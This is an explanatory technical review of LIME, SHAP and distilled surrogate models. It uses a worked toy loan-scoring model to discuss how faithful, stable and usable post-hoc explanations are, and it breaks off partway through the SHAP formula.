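# Faithfulness and usability of SHAP, LIME and distilled surrogate models

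## What post-hoc explanations are, and what makes them faithful or usable

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as an estimated chance of repayment. The items in the description (income, debt, years in the same job) are the model's features. Some models, like a short decision tree or a formula with a handful of coefficients, are small enough to read in full. Neural networks are too large for that. *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a network passes its input through many layers of multiplication and that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Nobody can trace that many by hand, so a neural network is a black box, meaning that people can give it cases and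 read its outputs but cannot directly follow how it gets from one to the other.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. SHAP, LIME and model distillation are three such procedures. Each queries the model as a black box on many inputs and summarises the outputs in a form a person can read. LIME fits a small formula to the model's outputs around one case, SHAP divides one prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, and distillation trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first across all inputs. A simple model that imitates a black box, whether near one case or across all inputs, is called a surrogate model.

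Many systems, such as postal sorting machines, are used without explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the people who set up the task could not fully specify what they wanted from it. A lender may want a fair model, for instance, but be unable to list in advance every way a model could be unfair. Accuracy on past loans does not show whether the model is fair. If the lender can see what drives the decisions, someone can at least look for a problem that nobody thought to test for.

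Using a simple model to explain a complex one predates the present wave of AI. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, which queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. They capped the trees at 15 internal nodes, and on four data sets the trees gave the same classification as the network in 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Two decades later Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, saw little prospect of a readable explanation that would be accurate for a complex model everywhere. They proposed LIME, which has to match the model only near the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP a year later in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They started from the view that a simple model is its own best explanation, while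 a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" to stand in for it. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, and that only one way of setting those contributions satisfies three properties they considered desirable.

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. An applicant whom the bank has turned down needs a local explanation, which gives the reasons for that decision. An auditor looking for bias across thousands of decisions needs a global one, which shows the general pattern. Feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed, can be done either way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts deaths in critical care. A global method gives age one score for the whole model,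 whereas a local method gives age a different score for each patient. A feature may matter a great deal overall but not at all for a particular person, or the reverse.

### A small loan model

It helps to have a model whose workings are fully known, so that anyone can check an explanation of it against the truth. Suppose a bank scores applicants on three yes/no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and long employment (E), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

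f = 0.1 + 0.6·I·D + 0.2·E

and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Three yes/no features allow only eight kinds of applicant.

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Long employment (E) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | declined |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | declined |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | declined |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | declined |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | declined |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | declined |
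| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

In this model, high income and low debt raise an applicant's score only in combination. High income adds 0.6 if debt is low and nothing if debt is high, so any single number reported as "the effect of income" is either an average of these values or a choice between them. Whether long employment matters depends on whether we are explaining the score or the approval decision. It always adds 0.2 to the score, but it never changes the decision, because it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.9 and the approval threshold is 0.5.

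### Faithfulness and plausibility

The applicant with high income, high debt and a short time in the job scores 0.1, and the bank declines. If the letter gives short employment as the reason, that explanation is false of this model, though many people would accept it because lenders do care about steady work. With ten years in the job, the applicant would have scored 0.3 and the bank would still have declined. Lower debt would have raised the score to 0.7. An applicant who believes the letter might wait for years, apply again and get the same answer.

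*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on models that process language, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg found many researchers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, presumably worse than an obviously useless one. The same concern now extends to language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these models, cites two studies from the same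 year in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

The opposite failure is an explanation that is true but unreadable. The eight-row table above is a perfectly faithful account of the loan model and is short enough to read. With thirty yes/no features, the same kind of table would be just as faithful but would have more than a billion rows. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing too low. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data had been used in the decision and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently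 concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues take much the same view in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list being "meaningful" to the audience and being accurate as separate requirements, and warn that detail which serves one can hurt the other. For example, a tornado warning leaves out nearly all of the forecasters' reasons for issuing it, which is appropriate for people who need to take shelter.

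People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If an attribution puts heavy weight on an applicant's postcode, it may be a wrong description of a sound model or an accurate description of a bad one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that a person cannot confidently tell which. For the same reason, an explanation's faithfulness does not depend on whether the model's answer was right, so a good method should explain the model's mistakes as accurately as its successes.

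That leaves indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the ones in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. An explanation that changes a lot between two nearly identical cases with the same output is then suspect. (How little an explanation changes under a small change of input, or when the procedure runs again, is its stability.)
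- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. This is what would justify a list of separate scores.

They do not endorse any of these assumptions, and the loan model shows why. A computer could store the eight rows of the table and look up the answer, or it could calculate the answer from the formula. The outputs would be identical but the processes would differ, contrary to the first assumption. A method that only queries the model cannot distinguish the two processes, so it can at most be faithful to how the output depends on the inputs. The assumption of independent contributions also fails, because income counts only when debt is low.

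Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who searches long enough will find one. They want researchers to ask instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Six years later, the field has no agreed way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses their definition, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

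### Fidelity

When an explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, it is easy to count how often it agrees with the original model. This agreement, measured on a stated set of inputs, is called fidelity. Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as a percentage of test cases and distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage that a model classifies correctly. On one of their data sets, which consisted of DNA sequences, the decision tree extracted from a neural network matched the correct class slightly more often than it matched the network's prediction (87.6% versus 85.7% of cases).

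Fidelity captures only part of faithfulness. A surrogate for the loan model might use the single rule "approve anyone with high income". It agrees with the bank's decision in six of the eight rows, a fidelity of 75%, and errs on the two applicants who have high income and high debt. If the bank's records contain no such applicants, the surrogate's fidelity on those records is 100%, even though it ignores debt, which the model uses in every approval. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

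Some researchers also use the terms loosely, treating "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms or using "fidelity" for tests that alter parts of the input and observe the output. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses such a test in experiments on image classifiers. Two of the training methods it covers could raise the measured fidelity of explanations, but they improved plausibility more consistently. So even under this looser meaning of fidelity, the plausibility of an explanation is poor evidence that it matches the model.

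### True to the model, or true to the world

A faithful explanation describes a model, but people often want to learn about the thing being modelled. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two situations. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank rejected them is asking about that bank's model, so a feature the model never uses should get no credit, however closely it tracks default in the population. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in the particular model, which may have used one gene from a correlated group and ignored the others. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of SHAP on both problems. The version that credits only the features the model uses gave loan applicants better advice on how to lower their predicted risk, while the version that shares credit among correlated features recovered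 more of the genes that mattered.

A faithful explanation of a model can mislead when read as a statement about the world. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model will use age to correct for that. An accurate attribution will report that the model relies on age, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that age is a risk factor. Advice based on a faithful explanation can mislead in the same way. In the loan model, paying off debt turns a refusal into an approval for anyone with high income, but determining whether it also makes that person more likely to repay requires evidence about borrowers beyond the model's formula.

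### What makes an explanation usable

Usability is how well people can read an explanation, understand the model through it and act correctly on it. Researchers can test each of these three abilities separately. The word also has other meanings. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, for example, Galinkin (2022) takes it to mean that a developer can modify the model based on the explanation.

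The most basic is reading, which means that a person can look at the explanation and say correctly what it contains, such as which feature has the largest score and in which direction it pushes the prediction. Length alone can prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues doubted that anyone could grasp a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if they could inspect every weight.

People may understand an explanation but still be unable to use it to predict the model's output. In the standard test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related test, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. An explanation of the loan model that lists income and debt as the two most important features is easy to read, but people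 may still think that a high income makes up for a high debt. If the explanation also includes the rule that the bank requires both high income and low debt, they can predict all eight decisions.

People can predict a model's output correctly without knowing the rule it follows. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify a series of graphs, with the relevant stretches highlighted. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is a reason to be careful with forward simulation but not a settled finding.

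The remaining ability, and usually the one people want most, is making better decisions. The other two do not guarantee it. A loan officer who can predict every output of the model may still not know which outputs are wrong, and so may overrule correct ones and accept mistakes.

Better decisions also do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. The explanations would still be false, because the highlights had nothing to do with the model's output. The example is extreme, but they note that any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

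Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use. At the computational level, a formula scores the explanation, for instance by its length or fidelity, and no people take part. A simplified human task, such as forward simulation with lay volunteers, costs more but tests people's understanding. The most demanding level tests the explanation with its intended users doing their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses or loan officers deciding on applications. Computational scores are by far the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that they can use that kind of explanation.

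## LIME: how it explains one prediction, and why its answers vary

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by listing the coefficients of a small local formula. Because LIME only queries the model, the same code works on a neural network, a random forest or a model behind a company's web service. But two people who run LIME on the same model and the same applicant can get different explanations, because of what LIME computes and the choices it leaves to the user.

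### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" means "the g that makes the bracket as small as possible". The symbols are:

- f, the black-box model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability it gives to one class, such as "will repay".
- G, the family of simple models allowed as explanations, and g, one member of it. In practice g is nearly always a linear formula, which adds up one coefficient for each feature present.
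- π_x, the proximity weight. It is close to 1 for an input z that resembles x and close to 0 for one that differs a lot. The 2016 paper uses exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
- L(f, g, π_x), the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x. For each sampled input, LIME squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies it by the proximity weight. The loss is the sum.
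- Ω(g), the complexity of g, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear formula or the depth of a decision tree.

The paper presents this as a "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off" because a longer formula can lower L but raises Ω. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, however, the user sets a maximum length of K features in advance, and LIME looks for the best fit within that limit rather than weighing fit against length. They did this by setting Ω to zero for any formula with at most K features and to infinity for anything longer.

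### The algorithm

1. Simplify the input. LIME rewrites the case as a list of yes/no items that a person can recognise. For a text, these are the words it contains. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. For a table of numbers, the default code splits each feature into four ranges, or bins, with a quarter of the data in each, and asks whether a value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.
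2. Perturb it. LIME makes many altered copies by switching items off at random. It deletes words, paints over superpixels or draws a value from another bin. The default for tables is 5,000 copies.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Weight each copy by its proximity to the original.
5. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME picks K items with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then finds their coefficients by weighted least squares.
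6. Show the coefficients, usually as a bar chart with positive and negative bars.

For tabular data, the second step treats the features as independent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the samples don't preserve even strong correlations in the data. LIME may therefore query the model about a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. KernelSHAP, one way of estimating SHAP values, solves almost the same regression with different weights.

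### LIME on the loan model

The applicant with high income, low debt and long employment, written (1,1,1), scores 0.9. Only eight inputs exist, so LIME can query the model on all of them and the result doesn't depend on chance. If all eight are weighted equally, the coefficient for high income is the average score with it minus the average score without it, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Low debt also gets 0.3, and long employment gets 0.2.

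Now suppose the fit uses only the applicant and the three inputs that differ from the applicant in one feature. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without high income, to 0.3 without low debt, and to 0.7 without long employment. The coefficients are now 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

A proximity kernel gives a value in between. If an input with one, two or three changes gets weight w, w² or w³ respectively, the coefficient for income is 0.6/(1 + w).

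| Weight w on a one-change input | High income | Low debt | Long employment | Formula's score for (1,1,1); model gives 0.9 | Formula's score for (0,0,0); model gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs equal) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.74 (LIME's default width) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.88 | −0.28 |
| almost 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

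*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives the default width as three-quarters of the square root of the number of features and argues that this is too wide for the explanation to be truly local. The loan model supports this argument, because with the default width LIME estimates income's effect at 0.34, much closer to its average effect over all applicants than to its effect on this one.

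The most important fact is that income and debt count only together. No row of the table shows this, because a linear formula has no term for it. The formula fitted with the narrowest kernel describes each single change perfectly, but it implies that losing both advantages would lower the output by 1.2 points, when the actual drop is 0.6.

The user might also ask for a single feature, to keep the explanation short. Income and debt tie exactly, so when LIME works from random samples, either one may look slightly stronger by chance. LIME will attribute the approval to income in about half the runs and to debt in the other half.

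### The original tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained two readable classifiers to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each to at most ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. That is good evidence that LIME identifies the right words, but the test didn't measure whether it gives them the right coefficients. On the loan model, any list naming all three features would get a perfect score, whether it gave income a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.6.

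In another test, they declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and wrote a program to simulate a user. The program marked a prediction as untrustworthy if LIME's formula gave a different answer without those words. Its judgments were more accurate with LIME than with any of three alternatives, for all four types of model.

The experiments with people used classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One classifier relied on accidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. It scored 94.0% on the usual test set but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A cleaned-up version scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the worse classifier. About 100 online workers in each condition saw explanations of a few posts and chose the classifier they expected to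 do better in the real world. They chose well with every method, and better with LIME than with a method that removes words one by one until the prediction changes. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words that looked irrelevant. Each series of three rounds of deletions took just under 11 minutes, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures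 may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

In these experiments with people, the flaw was the model's reliance on a word or a patch of background that anyone could recognise as irrelevant, so LIME only had to rank that feature near the top of its list. A declined applicant needs more from LIME, including meaningful coefficients and the same explanation each time it is run.

### Random perturbations

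LIME gives distant samples little weight, so fewer samples effectively count and its estimates are noisier. The 2016 paper "Why Should I Trust You?" nevertheless calls LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of this weighting.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of the problem. Both start from m repeated runs on the same case. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) checks whether the runs select the same features:

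VSI = average over all pairs of runs (a, b) of |F_a ∩ F_b| / p

Here F_a is the set of features that run a selected, |F_a ∩ F_b| is the number that both runs selected, and p is the number of features in each explanation. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks the numbers. For each feature, it takes the runs that selected the feature and puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient:

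coefficient ± 1.96 × √(variance of the coefficient)

It then computes, for each feature, the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and averages these shares. Both indices range from 0 to 100%.

The one-feature explanation of the loan model shows why both indices are necessary. Suppose that five of ten runs select income and the other five select debt. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 select the same feature, so the VSI is 44%. Each feature gets nearly the same coefficient whenever it is selected, so the CSI is close to 100%. The CSI is also lenient, because noisy estimates have wide intervals, which overlap easily.

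Visani and colleagues applied the indices to a credit model trained on data from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on one good payer, with seven features per explanation. When the kernel width and penalty were well chosen, the runs agreed, and the main reasons for the prediction were a high credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. When they were poorly chosen, each run gave a different formula for the same person. The check took about ten seconds on a laptop.

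Noise gets worse as the number of features grows. In a 100-variable version of the credit model, Visani and colleagues found that LIME gave almost all the variables similar, small coefficients. With so many variables, every sample is about equally far from the applicant, so the proximity weights no longer separate near samples from far ones. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, found a similar pattern in 22 data sets of business and hospital records, where each case is a sequence of events. They were promoting a rival method, but they measured all methods with the VSI and ten random seeds per case. When LIME explained a neural network, its VSI ranged from 0.96 to 0.28 and tended to fall as the sequences got longer. When it explained boosted decision trees, sequence length made little difference. A stability figure for LIME therefore applies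 only to the model and data set it was measured on.

More samples reduce this noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients of default tabular LIME approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they gave a formula for those values. For the loan model with equal weights, it gives the same 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. However, the number of samples their proof requires rises steeply as features are added or the kernel narrows. They acknowledge that the guarantee is hard to use in practice when the kernel width is below 1 and there are more than about ten features.

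### Kernel width

Widening the kernel makes the coefficients more stable but worsens the fit. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) measured both effects by running LIME at many widths on a one-feature model with a curved output. As the width grew, the CSI rose and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the line captures, fell. Widely spread points determine a line's slope more precisely than bunched ones, but a straight line fits a curve worse over a longer stretch.

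LIME's default code penalizes large coefficients. At very narrow widths, nearly all the proximity weights are tiny, so the penalty outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty because the model's outputs contain no measurement noise for it to smooth out.

Width can also make an important feature disappear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified LIME on a model with ten features that uses only two of them, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, LIME gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model depends on them equally. At a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

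This happens because LIME's coefficient compares the model's average output for samples inside the case's bin with its average output for samples outside. At one width, the weighted centre of the samples lies exactly in the middle of the bin, so for a linear model the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. The coefficient has opposite signs at slightly smaller and slightly larger widths. Rerunning LIME at the same width will not expose the error, because the coefficient stays at zero apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width.

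### Bins and image segments

Apart from sampling noise, the coefficients in default tabular LIME depend only on which bins a case's values fall into. Suppose one income bin runs from €40,000 to €60,000. Two applicants who earn €39,900 and €40,100 can get very different explanations, even if the bank's model gives them nearly the same score. Two who earn €41,000 and €59,000, and who share bins for every other feature, get the same explanation, even if the bank's cut-off is €50,000 and it approves only one of them.

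Variation in LIME's explanations that appears to come from binning can be sampling noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after binning the data, and measured each change against how much LIME's explanations vary when only the random seed changes. Binning appeared to alter the explanations in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the rerun noise in only two. Any claim that a setting destabilises LIME needs this comparison, which takes only some extra runs.

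For images, the user has to choose how to divide the picture into regions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They compared two standard superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes drawn around blocks of text. For each method, they reran LIME with new random samples and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

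| How the image is divided | Agreement between reruns | R² of LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Quickshift, the default image segmentation method in LIME's code, had the lowest agreement. Superpixel methods group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which suits photographs but splits a page of text into many irregular fragments, so LIME must estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. Layouts with finer grids were also less stable, which is consistent with the number of regions being a large part of the problem.

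The choice also affected what an analyst could discover. Models trained on this collection are known to rely on a shortcut, the identification codes printed on the pages. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and in 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10 its average rank was about 39, too low for anyone to notice, probably because SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. The difference is large, though it comes from a small sample.

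### Small changes to the input

Explanations can also change when the case itself changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with a local Lipschitz estimate. If e(x) is the vector of coefficients that explains x, then

L̂(x) = max over x′ within distance ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The fraction divides how far the explanation moved by how far the input moved, so a large value means that a tiny change of input can produce a very different explanation. On images of handwritten digits, faint noise that barely altered the classifier's probabilities considerably changed the explanations from all the methods tested, and LIME was among the worst affected. Unless both runs use the same random draws, though, some of the change in LIME's explanation is the sampling noise already described, and dividing by a small distance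 magnifies it.

Narrow kernels also increase this kind of instability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that explanations from a version of LIME for continuous inputs can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the perturbations, so halving the spread doubles this limit.

An explanation should sometimes change when the input does. If the loan applicant (1,1,1) goes into high debt and becomes (1,0,1), the coefficient for high income drops from 0.6 to 0 with the narrowest kernel. This drop is correct, because income makes no difference to the bank's score when debt is high. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also consider models that are themselves erratic. They suggest that someone debugging such a model will want an explanation that includes its quirks, while someone trying to understand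 the underlying phenomenon will want one that omits them.

How much LIME's explanations vary depends partly on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations for four types of tree-based model on data about phone customers, borrowers and employees. Random forests had the highest score on each of the three data sets (0.745 to 0.829). The lowest score overall was 0.524, for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on the employee data.

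### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to take more samples. In 2016, explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a large image network's prediction took about ten minutes. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, needed about 4.4 seconds per image on a modern graphics processor, so computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. But extra samples only remove sampling noise. They don't correct a badly chosen width, and they can't show whether income or debt matters more, because both coefficients converge on the same value.

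Another option is to remove the randomness. Fixing the random seed makes LIME give the same explanation each time, but the choice between income and debt is still just as arbitrary, and harder to notice. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, is better founded. It clusters the training rows and fits the formula to real rows near the case instead of invented ones, so the same case always gets the same explanation. Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor where there are few training rows. This is a serious drawback in lending, where unusual applicants may be the ones who most need an explanation.

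Bayesian versions of LIME treat each coefficient as uncertain. BayesLIME reports a range for each one, so a reader can see that income and debt are too close to rank. This makes the display more complicated, and a narrow range does not show that a straight line was the right shape to fit. BayLIME, a separate method, makes the result more stable by combining the samples with prior beliefs about which features matter. Someone has to supply those beliefs, and the more weight they carry, the less the explanation depends on the model it is meant to describe.

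OptiLIME, a method from Visani and colleagues, automates the choice of width. The user sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that meets it, which should also be the most stable. In their demonstration, the search took 60 evaluations for a single explanation. The chosen width also varies with the person whose prediction is being explained. In a model of mortality risk, one more year of age added 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. Readers comparing these figures need to know that they come from neighbourhoods of different sizes.

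The remaining repair changes the shape of the formula. Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's straight line with one that can bend at several points, and drew samples directly from the neighbourhood of the case. This cut the local surrogate's average error by 64.8% compared with LIME, across five data sets, three types of model and six kernel widths. Part of the gain came from the sampling, since an earlier method that samples locally but keeps the straight line cut the error by 47%. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped surrogate for the same purpose.

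In the loan model, one extra term for "high income and low debt together" would reproduce all eight scores exactly, but the reader would then have to understand a combination as well as the separate effects. That is easy with three features, but with thirty there are 435 possible pairs, and the formula is no longer the short one that made LIME attractive.

### Stable and still wrong

The earlier applicant, with high income, high debt and long employment, scores 0.3. If LIME queries all eight inputs and weights them equally, it assigns +0.3 to high income, −0.3 to high debt and +0.2 to long employment. This involves no randomness, so every run would give the same three numbers, and both stability indices would be 100%. Yet this applicant would also have scored 0.3 without high income. The +0.3 is the average effect of high income over all inputs, and it comes entirely from people with low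 debt.

LIME's explanations of real models can also be consistent but wrong. Lindl and colleagues explained 100 photographs ten times each with default LIME and with two versions that fill the hidden patches with realistic content. Default LIME was the most consistent, with an agreement of 0.889 out of 1, against 0.852 for their own version. But in a photograph that the model had to recognise as a band-aid, default LIME failed to pick out the band-aid, as did seven other ways of colouring in the hidden patches. A flat patch can resemble what it replaces, or its outline can reveal the object. Default LIME repeats the same uninformative replacement in every run, so its results can agree even when they are wrong. The more realistic version did find the band-aid, but took nearly three times as long to compute. Similarly, in the study of scanned documents, LIME's explanations were far more consistent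 with SLIC than with Quickshift, although the formula fitted the model less well.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on models simple enough for the researchers to know the correct explanations. LIME's explanations were the least robust of the three but the most accurate. Stability and correctness therefore need separate tests. Visani and colleagues also caution that their stability indices don't measure correctness, since LIME runs that agree with one another may still misrepresent the model.

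Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the formula fits, which is a partial safeguard. In the loan model with equal weights, R² is 0.71, which suggests that the formula is missing something. With only the applicant (1,1,1) and the three one-change neighbours, R² is 1, because the formula's four coefficients, counting the constant, can always match these four points. But if that applicant loses both high income and low debt, this formula predicts a score of −0.3, while the bank's model gives 0.3.

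## SHAP: how Shapley values are defined and estimated

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a model's score for one case and the model's average score, and divides it among the features. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a sum fairly among people who earned it together. LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that the user has to choose, but SHAP doesn't require that choice.

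### Adding features in every order

Suppose the bank's eight kinds of applicant are equally common, which makes the average score 0.35. The applicant with high income, high debt and long employment, (1,0,1), scores 0.3, which is 0.05 below average. To see which features account for the gap, we can start out knowing nothing about this applicant and learn the features one at a time.

With no information, the best guess is 0.35. Learning that income is high raises the guess to 0.5, the average score of high-income applicants. Learning that debt is high then lowers it to 0.2, and learning that employment is long raises it to 0.3. But if we learn about debt first, the guess drops from 0.35 to 0.2, and learning about income then doesn't change it, because income has no effect when debt is high. Each feature's credit therefore depends on the order, and since no order is more correct than the others,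 Shapley's rule averages the credit over all of them.

| Order in which we learn the features | High income | High debt | Long employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, employment | +0.15 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| income, employment, debt | +0.15 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| employment, income, debt | +0.15 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| debt, income, employment | 0 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| debt, employment, income | 0 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
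| employment, debt, income | 0 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.075 | −0.225 | +0.10 |

The three averages add up to −0.05, which is 0.3 minus 0.35. High debt is the main reason for the low score, and long employment partly offsets it. High income gets a small positive value, even though this applicant would score the same without it.

### The formula and the value function

Most models can't take an input with features missing, so SHAP needs a rule for what the model would output if it knew only some of them. That rule is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of known features, or coalition. The usual version fills the gaps from a table of other cases, the background data:

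v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the background rows z

The features in S keep the applicant's own values, x_S, and the rest come from the row z. The SHAP value of feature i, out of d features, is then

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what feature i adds to the coalition S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two. For high income, the formula gives

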